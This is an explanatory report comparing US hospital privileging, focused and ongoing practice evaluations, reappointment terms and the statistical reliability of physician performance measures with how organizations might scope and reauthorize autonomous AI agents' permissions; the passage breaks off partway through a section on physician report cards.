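# Physician privileging reviews as a model for reauthorizing autonomous AI agents

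## What is a clinical privilege, and why compare it with an AI agent's permission to act?

A clinical privilege is a hospital's permission for one clinician to provide a defined kind of care there, such as hernia repair. In the United States, a doctor needs this permission in addition to a state medical license, which covers the practice of medicine as a whole. Hospitals grant privileges for a fixed term, monitor the results during that term, and then renew, narrow or withdraw them. Organizations that use AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools, here with little or no human review of each action) must similarly decide what to let an agent do and for how long. This report compares the two because hospitals have decades of experience making such decisions about people under written rules.

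### From application to first operation

Suppose a general surgeon, a few years out of training, has accepted a job at a new hospital. The surgeon has a state license. *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO* (Olszyk, 2024), an article for chief medical officers, stresses that a license does not authorize a doctor to do particular procedures in a particular building, or establish that the doctor is competent to do them. The surgeon also has board certification, a specialty board's attestation that a doctor has trained in the specialty and passed its examinations. A hospital may count certification as evidence, but federal rules forbid it to make privileges depend on certification alone.

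The hospital begins with credentialing, its own check that the surgeon's record is real and current. *Credentialing & Privileging* (Evans, 2022), a set of teaching slides, lists what the medical staff office collects: the medical degree, residency training, license, board certification, privileges at earlier hospitals, malpractice history, two or three letters of recommendation, a statement of health and proof of continuing education. Where possible, the office confirms each item with its primary source, such as the medical school for the degree. The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals* (2018), the rulebook of a private body that accredits US hospitals, gives the risk of fraudulent documents as the reason. Olszyk recounts a 1980s court case in which a patient died under the care of a "Dr. Michelle LaBella", who was actually Morton Canton, a fugitive with no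 medical qualifications. The hospital must also check the applicant's photo identification and query the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal register of malpractice payments and adverse actions against clinicians.

A surgeon with a clean record still needs privileging, which determines what they may do in the operating room. The surgeon marks the operations and kinds of care they want to provide on a form for their specialty, and the department chair approves all, some or none of them. The form goes to a credentials committee and then to the medical executive committee, which acts for the medical staff, the self-governing body of the hospital's privileged clinicians. According to Evans, the hospital's chief executive signs next, and privileges become final only when the chair of the governing board, or a delegate, also signs.

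Hospitals can make some privileging decisions faster. The Joint Commission's (2025) requirements for 2026 allow the board to delegate decisions on uncomplicated applications to a committee of at least two of its voting members. The chief executive may also grant temporary privileges, for up to 120 days, to a new applicant whose file is complete and awaiting review. Olszyk advises chief medical officers to resist pressure for speed because quick approvals are the ones that later come up in lawsuits.

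After the board approves, the surgical service adds the surgeon to a roster of every practitioner's surgical privileges, which operating-room staff can consult. The surgeon can now operate, but the Joint Commission requires a limited period of closer review, called focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), for every newly requested privilege, even when the applicant has an excellent record elsewhere. For a surgeon, this usually involves proctoring, in which a qualified colleague reviews cases before, during or after the operation.

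A clinical privilege allows one person to do a specific list of tasks in one place. CMS (2008), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance program, tells its hospital inspectors that a hospital cannot grant a privilege for work it does not do, whatever the applicant's ability. Anything beyond the approved list needs a new appraisal and the board's approval. In one of Evans's teaching cases, "Dr. S" tries a new way of repairing a hip after reading the manufacturer's handout, with no training and no proctor, and cuts the patient's sciatic nerve. Dr. S was presumably entitled to repair hips, but nobody had asked whether that covered the new method.

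People disagree about how finely to divide the list. CMS wants the medical staff to judge competence for "each task or activity" within a clinician's privileges. Olszyk recommends "core privileges", a single bundle covering what any trained surgeon in the field should be able to do, because long lists are laborious to administer. But granting the bundle means assuming that someone who is good at most of its contents is good at the rest, while an assessor working through a long list would at least have to consider each item.

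### What Medicare and the Joint Commission require

Two sets of rules govern this procedure. To take part in Medicare, a hospital must meet the federal conditions of participation. It can show that it meets them through accreditation by the Joint Commission, a nonprofit founded in 1951, so many of the commission's standards follow the federal text closely.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) for medical staff requires a hospital to have an organized medical staff that examines candidates' credentials, makes recommendations to the governing body and "periodically" appraises its members. The staff's bylaws must contain criteria for granting privileges and a procedure for applying them, and doctors must form the majority of any executive committee. The companion rule on governing bodies, which the Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk* lists alongside the commission's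 own standards, makes the board legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. The board appoints the staff after considering the existing members' recommendations, on the basis of individual character, competence, training, experience and judgment. Doctors therefore assess other doctors, but the board makes the final decision and need not include any doctors.

The Joint Commission adds most of the procedural requirements. It calls for an "objective, evidence-based process" and lists the evidence: license, relevant training, physical ability to do the work, peer recommendations, performance data from any other hospital where the applicant holds privileges and, at renewal, performance in the hospital itself. It requires monitoring both before and after the hospital grants privileges. A clinician who loses privileges over quality of care must be able to have a hearing before a committee that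 includes impartial peers, and to appeal.

Neither body tells a hospital how many hernia repairs a surgeon should have done. The *SNMMI/ACR/ASNC/SCMR Joint Credentialing Statement for Cardiac PET/MRI*, from four medical imaging and cardiology societies, notes that the Joint Commission requires a system for granting privileges but does not specify the qualifications. It also notes that privileges do not usually transfer from one hospital to another, so a surgeon who changes hospitals usually has to go through the process again.

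Telemedicine is the main exception. Several hospitals whose patients see a remote doctor by video may all rely on the privileging decision of the doctor's home hospital if each has a written agreement with it, the doctor holds privileges there and the doctor's license is valid in the patients' state. Each receiving hospital must review the doctor's work and report to the home hospital at least every adverse event caused by the remote service and every complaint.

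### From letters of introduction to ongoing review

In the nineteenth century, hospitals needed to attract doctors, who until then had worked from offices or made house calls. Olszyk describes a process for admitting them that typically required only a license and a letter of introduction. Hospitals later began asking for proof of residency, certification, insurance and litigation history.

Much of the pressure came from lawsuits. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old who had broken a leg playing college football lost it below the knee because an emergency-room doctor put the plaster cast on too tightly. Courts had often treated doctors as independent contractors and not held hospitals liable for their errors, but after *Darling* a hospital could be directly liable. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a patient whose leg was paralyzed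 by a hip operation discovered that other hospitals had suspended the surgeon's privileges or refused the surgeon a staff position for incompetence. The court held that the hospital had a duty to find this out. After that, hospitals that relied on references and reputation risked legal liability as well as harm to patients.

Both rulings pushed hospitals to check clinicians more carefully when they first applied. The Joint Commission's 2018 manual describes the traditional process as "procedural, cyclical", with hospitals evaluating clinicians when they first granted privileges and every two years after that. A surgeon whose results worsened a month after renewal might not face another formal evaluation for 23 months.

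The commission's remedy had two parts. Ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE) is a routine review of performance data on every privileged clinician, which continues between renewals. Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is a closer review, used when a privilege is new or a clinician's care has raised questions. The names seem to date from 2007, but the evidence for that year is thin. It comes from a footnote in an unsigned blog post, *Credentialing, Privileging, and Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE and OPPE)* (2016). According to the same post, the commission renamed its older "peer review" in 2004. The 2018 manual still presented both evaluations as new concepts, but they have since become established. When the commission rewrote and renumbered its medical staff chapter for 2026, it assured hospitals in its webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025) that the expectations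 had not changed.

### Renewal every two or three years

Reappointment is the decision, made at the end of each term, whether to renew a clinician's staff membership and privileges. The medical staff office verifies the license again and gathers the performance reviews, and the file goes through the same committees to the board. The board can continue, limit or revoke any privilege. It can also renew for less than the full term if the credentials committee wants to watch a clinician more closely.

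The federal regulation requires periodic appraisals but has never set the length of the term. CMS recommended an appraisal at least every 24 months, and the Joint Commission set a maximum of two years. On November 2, 2022, CMS approved the commission's proposal to raise the limit, and the commission's standard now allows three years, or less where the law requires it. CMS confirmed the approval in a March 2023 letter, reproduced in NAMSS's *Transitioning an Organization to a Three-Year Reappointment Schedule* (2023), and said it was updating its own guidance. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) updates dozens of passages, but not the one with the 24-month recommendation.

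The case for extending the term from two years to three was largely about workload. Meldi and Ford (2023), in *Revised EP for Licensed Practitioner Evaluations*, report that a reappointment can often take six months and costs an estimated $600 to $800 per applicant. For a medical staff of 600, the change would cut files from 300 to 200 a year and save $60,000 to $80,000 annually. They also argue that reappointment largely duplicates ongoing monitoring, so time saved on reappointment can go into monitoring. Meldi sits on the board of NAMSS, the association of the staff who process these files, which had campaigned for the change, and Ford runs its advocacy. Meldi and Ford offer no data on whether patients fare better or worse under the longer term.

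NAMSS's sample documents for hospitals are slightly at odds with the argument about monitoring. They also lengthen the interval between OPPE reports, from nine months to twelve. They raise the minimum caseloads for renewal in proportion to the longer term, from 500 anesthesia cases in 24 months to 750 in 36, and from 20 robot-assisted gynecological operations to 30. The yearly average stays the same, but a surgeon could now meet the minimum by doing all 30 operations in the first year and none in the next two.

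Some states still hold hospitals to the shorter term. Arkansas requires reappointment at least every two years, and Alaska requires it every year or, with the governing body's approval, every second year. The Joint Commission's list of state rules shows no time limit in California's hospital regulations, but JD Supra's *California Law May Limit Hospitals’ Ability* describes a separate state statute on doctors' conduct. Under that statute, a doctor commits unprofessional conduct by practicing at a hospital that has at least five physicians on staff and appointment terms longer than two years. A California hospital that adopted the new term could therefore put its doctors' licenses at risk.

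### What an AI agent is, and what permission means for one

An AI agent has four parts: a model, instructions, tools and memory. The model is a trained neural network, usually a large language model, that takes in text and often images and produces text. The operator writes the standing instructions, which set out the goal, the rules and the matters to refer to a person. Tools are software functions that carry out actions based on the model's output, such as searching a database, sending a message, running code or placing an order. Memory is whatever the system stores between steps or jobs.

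These parts work in a loop. Software passes the model its instructions, the task and any relevant memory. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A task may take a few steps or many hundreds.

A model alone can only produce output, and the surrounding software must carry out its requests before anything changes in a bank account or an appointment book. An agent's permission to act is, in practice, the set of requests that the software will carry out, including which tools and data the agent can use, up to what limit, and whether a person must approve the action. A hospital might let a scheduling agent read the calendar, move routine appointments within the same week and text the patients, but require a clerk to approve any cancellation of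 surgery. The agent may be able to cancel the surgery and still lack permission to do it alone, just as a surgeon who learned robotic surgery elsewhere may have no privilege to perform it at a new hospital.

An operator can also restrict an agent through its instructions, but this is weaker than withholding a tool. A model sometimes fails to follow instructions, whereas an agent cannot directly call a tool that the operator never connected. Some tools are very broad, however. Permission to run code on a computer covers thousands of different acts, so the operator faces the same choice as a hospital deciding between a core bundle of privileges and a long list of individual ones.

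Surgeons and AI agents both do a wide range of work, including cases that nobody listed in advance, and nobody can check their every act beforehand without doing much of the work again. Whoever grants them permission to act therefore has to rely on a defined scope, a track record within that scope, and an end date that requires a new decision. For a surgeon that decision is reappointment, and for an agent it would be reauthorization, a decision at a set date or after a set event on whether the agent may keep its permissions.

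## How do ongoing and focused reviews work?

A hospital builds a clinician's track record through focused reviews (FPPE), which cover new or questioned privileges, and routine ongoing reviews (OPPE). Since January 2026, the Joint Commission has covered FPPE in standard MS.18.02.01 and OPPE in MS.18.02.03. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026), a slide deck from the commission's standards staff, matches these to the old numbers, MS.08.01.01 and MS.08.01.03, which older guidance still uses. The standards list what each review must include but leave the indicators and the thresholds for concern to each hospital's medical staff.

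Suppose the general surgeon who joined a new hospital has been operating there for a year and now wants to repair hernias with a surgical robot, controlling the instruments from a console. Most of the rules in this imaginary example come from real hospital policies and the commission's guidance.

### The first cases under a new privilege

The surgeon already has a privilege for open hernia repair, but this hospital treats the robotic operation as a separate privilege that needs its own focused review (FPPE). The review gathers evidence of competence at this hospital, so the Joint Commission's guidance page *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, documented experience or reputation, and long-standing members of staff need the review too.

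The length of a review can depend on the person's experience. The Joint Commission's *Standards BoosterPak for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation/Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE/OPPE)* (2013), an older guide with practical suggestions, allows different durations for people coming straight from a residency elsewhere, people from the hospital's own residency (whose work the staff have already seen) and people who arrive with a record of their results. It also warns that taking a course does not prove competency, which applies to the weekend training that often comes with a new device.

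Before any review starts, the hospital must have set its criteria and decided how to draw up a monitoring plan for the specific privilege, how to set the review's length, and when to bring in an outside reviewer. Under the commission's rule, the review period begins when the hospital grants the privilege, even a temporary one. If a clinician receives temporary privileges on July 1 and the board does not meet until September 15, the review runs from July 1. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Policy (FPPE)* (2022) instead starts the period at the clinician's first admission or first use of the privilege. A surgeon who waited four months for a suitable patient would use up four months of the review under the commission's rule but none under UCSF's.

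Reviewing every item on a long privilege list separately would take a lot of time, so the 2013 guide lets hospitals group very similar procedures and assess, for example, any ten cases from the group, as long as they cover more than one procedure. The surgeon's hospital groups robotic repair of groin hernias with robotic repair of abdominal-wall hernias and asks for ten cases that include both. Like core privileges, this grouping assumes that skill at one operation carries over to similar ones.

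### What a proctor does

Stanford Health Care's *Initial Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (IFPPE) for New Providers, New Privileges* (2025) describes three forms of proctoring:

- In prospective proctoring, the surgeon presents the case and the planned treatment before carrying it out.
- In concurrent proctoring, the proctor watches the operation live. For care that involves no procedure, the proctor can watch the clinician assess the patient and check the treatment orders as they are written.
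- In retrospective proctoring, the proctor reads the patient's record afterward and may interview the staff who were involved.

Having a surgeon present a case before operating can reveal poor judgment about whether to operate at all, but only live observation shows how the surgeon handles tissue. A chart review is easier to arrange, but it depends heavily on what the surgeon chose to write down and comes too late to help the patient.

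Proctors, even those in the operating room, are there mainly to evaluate the clinician rather than to protect the patient. Stanford's proctors work for the hospital as evaluators, not as consultants or mentors, and have no duty to the patient to step in if the care appears deficient. They may still give emergency treatment for complications, and UCSF's policy says that its proctors should. Both hospitals promise to defend proctors against lawsuits over their proctoring. A proctor who has concerns about the clinician's competence must promptly tell the head of the department or service. At Stanford, the service chief or the credentials committee can then suspend the clinician's privileges immediately if patients are at risk.

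Under its *Proctoring Protocol for Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2025), Huntington Hospital in California gives a surgeon under review a list of eligible proctors. The surgeon must tell them about planned operations and arrange for them to attend. At least two people must share the proctoring, and colleagues from the surgeon's own practice may do no more than half of it, unless the department finds good reason for an exception. One trip to the operating room normally counts as one case, however many procedures the surgeon performs. The surgeon doesn't need a proctor in an emergency.

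For each operation, Huntington's proctor uses a form to assess whether the patient needed the surgery, whether the record documents consent, and how well the surgeon handled preparation, technique, aftercare, and any complications, including recognizing them. The proctor also assesses general matters such as teamwork and the quality of the notes. Covering much more than whether the operation succeeded matters when the proctor reviews only a handful of cases and most patients would probably do well anyway.

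The imaginary hospital also adopts a UCSF rule. When the department requires live observation to establish competence in a procedure, only cases the clinician completes as planned count toward the total. In the fourth robotic repair, the surgeon finds dense scar tissue and finishes with open surgery instead. This may well have been the right decision, and the proctor can record it as good judgment, but the surgeon now needs an eleventh case.

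### How the first review ends

A review ends successfully when the clinician completes the required cases in time and the care meets the hospital's standard. At Huntington, the department chair or another medical staff leader then releases the clinician from proctoring and notifies the credentials and medical executive committees. If the results are unsatisfactory, the governing board decides whether to extend the proctoring, modify the privilege, or end it.

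All three hospitals let their departments decide how many cases a review must cover, rather than setting a number in general policy. The departments usually put the number on the privilege form for the specialty. The hospitals also differ on how long a review may last and on what happens when a clinician doesn't complete it in time.

| | Huntington Hospital | UCSF Medical Center | Stanford Health Care |
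|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete | 120 days recommended, within a 24-month provisional period | 12 months | 12 months |
| Extension | For a limited time, with approval | Up to 6 months if the clinician has too few cases | With the credentials committee's approval |
| Choice of proctor | Clinician contacts proctors from a list | Department chair and clinician agree on one | Service chief, unless the chief assigns someone else |
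| If time runs out | Privilege expires; clinician normally waits at least 6 months to reapply | Counts as giving up the privilege voluntarily | Counts as resigning the privilege; clinician may reapply at once with a plan |

Huntington also allows exceptions that are hard to reconcile with the commission's rule. The department chair, with the chief of staff's agreement, may excuse a clinician from some or all proctoring if an affiliated institution has employed their skills for at least two years and supplies performance data and a letter confirming current competence. A board-certified former member who completed proctoring while previously at the hospital may also be excused with the board's approval. A hospital could waive proctoring and still conduct FPPE by reviewing charts or other data, but Huntington's protocol also mentions an "FPPE waiver" for people from affiliates, which the commission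 does not allow.

The surgeon finishes the eleventh robotic repair after seven months. The proctors' reports are satisfactory, and the department chair ends the focused review.

### Routine review

From then on, robotic hernia repair falls under OPPE along with the surgeon's other privileges. Each department chooses the data it will collect, and the medical staff approves the choice. Under the Joint Commission's guidance page *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, the medical staff also decides who reviews the results, which could be the department chair, the whole department, the credentials committee, the medical executive committee or a special committee.

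The commission wants both quantitative and qualitative data. Quantitative data include infection rates after procedures, trends in length of stay and the share of notes that doctors sign on time. Qualitative data come from charts, complaints and conversations with nurses, consultants and others who work with the clinician. A count can show that a doctor recorded a physical examination within 24 hours of admission, but not whether the examination was any good. When the data concern the quality of care, the commission expects the reviewer to have qualifications essentially equal to the clinician's.

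The 2013 guide suggests two or three general measures for the entire medical staff, such as overdue records, complaints or how quickly doctors answer their pages. Departments then add their own. Anesthesiologists might track damaged teeth and headaches after spinal anesthesia, while gynecologists might track injuries to the ureter and hospital stays of more than four days after a hysterectomy. The guide encourages hospitals to use data they already collect for billing or quality programs. This keeps the work manageable, but the data that are easiest to obtain may be a poor measure of an individual doctor's skill.

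The 2026 standard requires only "periodic evaluation", but the commission's guidance, last reviewed in 2022, sets a maximum of 12 months between reviews of the results. In 2013 the commission wanted reviews more often than once a year, and many hospitals chose every six to eight months so that they would have three sets of results by the two-year renewal. A hospital that reviews annually and renews every three years also ends up with three sets, but a problem that begins just after one review can go unexamined for almost a year. Commission surveyors also hold hospitals to any stricter interval in their own policies. Vargas lists, among other failures, hospitals that promised reviews twice a year and carried them out only at the two-year reappointment.

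The hospital must use the results when it analyzes them rather than wait for the renewal date. The privilege usually continues, but the reviewers can also limit or revoke it, or open an FPPE if they see a performance problem. A hospital may also revoke a privilege that nobody needs any longer, or suspend one that the clinician has stopped using, which also suspends the data collection. The clinician must ask to reactivate a suspended privilege before using it again.

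The imaginary hospital reviews its surgeons every six months. It tracks returns to the operating room, infections, complaints and late records, and sends each surgeon a scorecard that compares them with their colleagues. The 2013 guide recommends such comparisons because they can prompt doctors to correct themselves. The surgeon's first two scorecards are unremarkable.

### Clinicians with few cases

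Both reviews must include work that the clinician did at the hospital that granted the privileges. Two hospitals that share a Medicare certification number count as one organization and can pool their data. If hospitals in the same chain have separate numbers, each can use the others' data only as a supplement to its own.

This is difficult for low-volume clinicians, such as a doctor who covers a few on-call shifts a year or gives an occasional consultation. For them, a hospital may use data from another Medicare-certified organization where the doctor holds the same privileges, after checking that the data are relevant, recent and accurate. The hospital must still have a process for collecting its own data. The commission does not give a reason on its guidance pages, but a surgeon's results depend partly on the equipment and the team, so good results at one hospital are incomplete evidence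 of how the surgeon will perform at another.

Under Stanford's policy, doctors who rarely attend patients at its Tri-Valley hospital may, with approval, submit up to half of their required proctored cases from an outside institution, and neonatologists may submit all of them. This fits the commission's guidance only if the hospital also gathers some local evidence in another way.

Reviewers also need to interpret an absence of events. The 2013 guide for hospitals states that "zero data is data". Having no infections in 60 operations is a good result, but having none is no evidence of a surgeon's current skill if the surgeon has not operated. When a clinician has stopped doing a procedure, the hospital should find out why, and whether they are taking those patients elsewhere. According to the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*, the 2026 manual for its inspectors,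 surveyors ask how the medical staff appraises members who treated no patients at the hospital during the review period.

UCSF tells its departments to set a minimum number of cases for rarely used privileges. If a clinician falls short, the department chair plans a focused review (FPPE) or asks the clinician to withdraw the privilege. Under the Joint Commission's standards, a hospital must obtain peer recommendations at renewal only if it has too little data on the clinician. The peers must work in the same discipline, know the clinician's ability firsthand, and comment on areas such as technical skill, judgment and communication. The hospital therefore relies more heavily on colleagues' opinions when it has seen little of a clinician's work, a partial return to the letters of recommendation that ongoing review (OPPE) was meant to supplement.

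### When an indicator goes out of range

A hospital must define in advance which single incidents or trends will trigger a focused review of an existing privilege. The 2013 guide suggests triggers such as rising infection rates, repeated returns to surgery, unnecessary tests, failure to follow clinical guidelines and very low caseloads. It gives "three instances in three months" as an example threshold. UCSF also opens a closer review when a clinician has three or more malpractice claims within five years, or when there are concerns about professional behavior. UCLA Health's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (Proctoring)* (2014) includes events outside the hospital among its triggers, such as a challenge to the clinician's license or the loss of privileges elsewhere.

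If the threshold is too low, competent doctors spend months under review because of bad luck, and if it is too high, the hospital overlooks real problems. The 2013 guide advises hospitals to suspect that their indicators are not sensitive enough if their OPPE never identifies anyone.

In the surgeon's second year of robotic operating, three patients have to return to the operating room within three months, which meets the hospital's threshold for review. The department chair asks a colleague with the same privileges to read the charts. One patient bled after restarting a blood thinner too early, against the surgeon's instructions. The other two had bowel injuries from robotic hernia repairs. The number of returns justified a review, but the charts were needed to interpret it. The chair might have closed the matter after seeing only the first patient's chart.

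The chair opens an FPPE for robotic hernia repair alone. Under the commission's 2013 guidance and UCSF's policy, a focused review should affect only the privilege in question, so the surgeon can continue to do open hernia repairs and other operations. UCSF says the review is a means of assessment and not a punishment, but failing it can lead to disciplinary action.

At UCSF, the department chair writes the plan for a review that arises from peer review, and the credentials committee and executive medical board approve it. The plan must have a time limit and may draw on direct observation, chart review, simulation, interviews with colleagues or toxicology tests. The commission requires hospitals to have a process for managing clinicians' health, separate from discipline, for cases where illness or impairment might be the cause.

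The choice of reviewer now matters more, because the surgeon could lose the privilege after an unfavorable report. The 2013 guide suggests an outside reviewer when the available colleagues are the clinician's economic competitors. UCSF seeks one when nobody on its staff has the necessary expertise, when its own reviewers cannot agree, or when the department chair or the president of the medical staff thinks an outsider would be more objective. It looks first to other University of California medical centers and affiliated institutions.

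At the imaginary hospital, the other robotic surgeons compete with the surgeon under review for referrals, so the hospital brings in a proctor, a surgeon from another city, to observe the next eight robotic repairs. If all eight go well, the chair will end the review and return the surgeon to routine monitoring. After five cases, the proctor reports that the surgeon twice pulled dangerously hard on the bowel while separating it from scar tissue. The chair stops the surgeon's robotic operations and arranges simulator training. The proctor then observes three more cases and sees the same fault in one.

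The commission's 2013 guide lists several outcomes that are still possible: further education, counseling, more proctoring, and suspension or revocation of the specific privilege. Under the guide, a hospital should also apply its remedies consistently to everyone under review for the same privilege. The credentials committee concludes that more training is unlikely to be enough and recommends revocation. The medical executive committee agrees.

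### Hearings, appeals and the national data bank

The surgeon can contest the recommendation through the hearing and appeal that the commission requires. The same right applies when a hospital refuses reappointment, or denies, reduces or suspends a privilege, for reasons that may relate to quality of care. The hospital must have a way to schedule hearings, a set procedure for them and an appeal process that involves the governing body. Its bylaws set out the details, and the process may differ for people who hold privileges but aren't members of the medical staff.

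At the hearing, the surgeon argues that the outside proctor happened to see unusually difficult cases. The committee compares the proctor's reports with the charts of the two injured patients, finds the same fault in both, and supports revocation. The surgeon appeals to the board, which upholds the decision. The surgeon may no longer repair hernias with the robot at this hospital but keeps the privilege for open repair.

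If the surgeon had instead failed to complete the first ten proctored cases in time, the privilege could have ended without a hearing. Under Huntington's protocol, a privilege expires automatically, with no right to a hearing, if the clinician did not take the steps needed to finish proctoring. UCSF likewise gives no hearing to anyone who runs out of time and cannot get an extension. This is reasonable when the only problem is a shortage of patients, since the hospital has made no finding against the clinician. But a hospital with undisclosed doubts about a clinician could also let the deadline pass and avoid having to defend those doubts before a panel.

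Much of the evidence in these cases stays private. Huntington keeps proctoring reports in a confidential file, forbids staff to reproduce them and relies on a California law that shields them from civil lawsuits. Another hospital considering the surgeon must therefore learn of the revocation some other way, such as through the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). The commission's surveyors ask each hospital how it reports revocations and limits on privileges to state and federal authorities and to databases such as the NPDB.

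Hospitals must query the data bank again whenever they renew a clinician's privileges. A single query shows only what the data bank contains that day. Hospitals can instead enroll a clinician in Continuous Query, a service that sends them new reports as the data bank receives them. Vargas explains that this satisfies the renewal requirement as long as the hospital has a record of its first query and can tell surveyors that no updates have come in. The service does not ensure that anyone acts on a report, and surveyors have found hospitals that used it but could not show that they had considered the results at reappointment.

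## What do the reviews measure, and can the numbers tell a weak doctor from an unlucky one?

Hospitals commonly group their data on clinicians under six general competencies, which US residency programs also use to assess trainees. The table describes them and gives examples of what a hospital might count under each. The descriptions of the last four draw on *Assessment of Competencies Beyond Medical Knowledge* (2023), a presentation from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology.

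| Competency | What it covers | What a hospital might count |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | Diagnosis, treatment and procedures | Infections; returns to the operating room |
| Medical knowledge | Knowing the science and applying it | Board certification; tests ordered in line with guidelines |
| Practice-based learning and improvement | Using evidence; reflecting on one's own practice | Continuing education; response to earlier feedback |
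| Interpersonal and communication skills | Dealing with patients, families, colleagues and the wider health system | Patient surveys; ratings by nurses |
| Professionalism | Ethical behavior, accountability, knowing when to seek help | Complaints; overdue records |
| Systems-based practice | Patient safety, coordination of care, the doctor's role in the system | Length of stay; cost per case |

Reviews measure outcomes (what happened to the patient, such as an infection), process (what the doctor did, such as prescribing a statin for heart disease), conduct (how the doctor treats patients and colleagues) and paperwork. The scorecard for the imaginary surgeon in the previous section had two outcome measures (returns to the operating room and infections), one of conduct (complaints), one of paperwork (late records) and none of process. Patients presumably care most about outcomes, but an outcome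 is hard to attribute to one doctor. Late records are easy to count and usually the doctor's own fault, but a surgeon who signs every note on time may still operate badly.

*A Multifaceted Organizational Physician Assessment Program* (Leep Hunderfund, Park and colleagues, 2017) examined seven kinds of assessment that the Mayo Clinic used on 233 internists, neurologists and psychiatrists, and none measured clinical outcomes. The only direct measure of process was whether doctors signed their notes on time, which they did in 96% of cases. The rest covered costs, complaints and compliments, and the opinions of patients, trainees and colleagues. These doctors mainly saw outpatients, and a surgical department would probably have more outcomes to count.

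The Mayo scores also correlated little with one another. Doctors whom trainees rated highly tended to get better ratings from patients, and neurologists with higher costs tended to get worse ratings from their peers, but both correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.27) and no others were statistically significant. Leep Hunderfund and colleagues conclude that most of the assessments offer distinct perspectives on performance. They may be right, but scores with a lot of chance variation also correlate weakly, even when they measure the same thing.

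### Whose result was it, and how sick was the patient?

Attribution means deciding which doctor a result belongs to. This is fairly simple for an operation, although the anesthesiologist and nurses also affect how the patient does. It is much harder for hospitalists, who look after inpatients in shifts. In *Performance Evaluation Program for Individual Physicians Directional at Best*, Whitcomb (2014), a hospitalist, describes receiving an OPPE report. The report compared 45 of Whitcomb's cases with 4,530 from colleagues on costs, readmissions and deaths, although several hospitalists had shared the care of each patient. Whitcomb argues that such results belong to the group. But OPPE exists to inform decisions about privileges, which a hospital can renew or revoke only for individual doctors.

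Hospitals and researchers therefore adopt rules for attributing care to doctors. Mayo attributed the whole cost of an episode of care to the doctor with the highest billing code on the first day, even if other doctors ordered tests later. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) attributed operations to the surgeon and long-term patients to the specialist they had seen most often over three years. Such rules treat all doctors alike, but a doctor can still be held responsible for someone else's decision.

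Risk adjustment allows for differences between patients. A statistical model uses facts such as age and other illnesses to estimate each patient's chance of a complication. The hospital adds up these chances to get an expected number of complications, then compares it with the number that occurred. A surgeon with six complications when eight were expected has done better than a surgeon with three when two were expected.

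A risk-adjustment model can use only recorded information, and doctors disagree even about how sick a patient is. In *Mind the gap*, surgeons and anesthesiologists graded the same 684 patients on a standard scale of fitness for surgery. Surgeons put 69% in the two healthiest grades, while anesthesiologists put 47% there. A model that used the surgeons' grades would predict fewer complications, which would make the surgeons' actual results look worse. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review, warns that referral patterns and hospital resources can also distort results despite sophisticated adjustment. A surgeon who accepts patients that others have turned down may look worse for reasons missing from the data.

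### How much of a score is luck?

Perfect attribution and adjustment would still leave chance. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measured score that reflects real differences between clinicians and not chance. Nieser and Harris (2024), in *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, explain that, under simple assumptions, it also equals the correlation between two scores for the same doctors, each based on a different sample of patients from the same period. For a rate, such as the share of patients who have a complication, the formula is:

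reliability = V / (V + p(1 − p)/n)

Here V is the variance between doctors' true rates (the square of their standard deviation), p is the average rate and n is the number of cases per doctor. The term p(1 − p)/n is the variance that chance alone would produce in a doctor's observed rate. It shrinks as n grows, so reliability rises toward 1.

Suppose a group of surgeons has an average complication rate of 5%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance of their true rates, V, is then 0.02², or 0.0004. If each surgeon has done 50 cases, chance adds a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / 50, or 0.00095. Reliability is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.00095), or about 0.30, so 70% of the variation between the surgeons' scores is luck. With 150 cases each, reliability would be 0.56. Reaching 0.70, a common threshold for good reliability, takes about 277 cases each, and reaching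 0.80 takes 475.

Suppose the hospital opens a focused review (FPPE) of any surgeon with five or more complications in 50 cases, which is at least twice the average. A surgeon whose true rate is average has about a 10% chance of reaching that number. A surgeon whose true rate is 10% has a 57% chance, so the hospital would miss more than four in ten such surgeons. If true rates follow a bell curve, fewer than one surgeon in a hundred has a rate that high, and nearly every surgeon reviewed will have a true rate well below 10%.

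The surgeon with exactly five complications has an observed rate of 10%, but the best estimate of the true rate is about 6.5%, which is the department's 5% average plus 30% of the gap between that average and the observed rate. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. A scorecard that shows the raw 10% next to the department's 5% makes the surgeon look much worse than the evidence supports.

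Estimates of reliability can mislead. Some analysts replace p in the formula with each doctor's own observed rate. For a surgeon with no complications, this makes the chance term zero and reliability exactly 1, whether the surgeon has done five cases or 500. Nieser and Harris compared 14 ways of estimating reliability on data from Veterans Affairs hospitals. For one measure, whether patients at high risk of suicide had a documented safety plan, the estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. When they cut the data to a median of 23 patients per hospital, the range was 0.35 to 0.62. The methods disagree more when there are few cases, as there often are for a single doctor.

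### Diabetes report cards and surgeons' death rates

In *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards” for Assessing the Costs*, Hofer, Hayward and colleagues (1999) tested report cards for 232 doctors by following their 3,642 patients with type 2 diabetes. The doctors worked at three sites: a large health maintenance organization (HMO), a university teaching clinic and a group of private practices. The researchers scored all the doctors on hospital admissions and office visits, and scored those at the HMO on laboratory use and blood sugar control as well.

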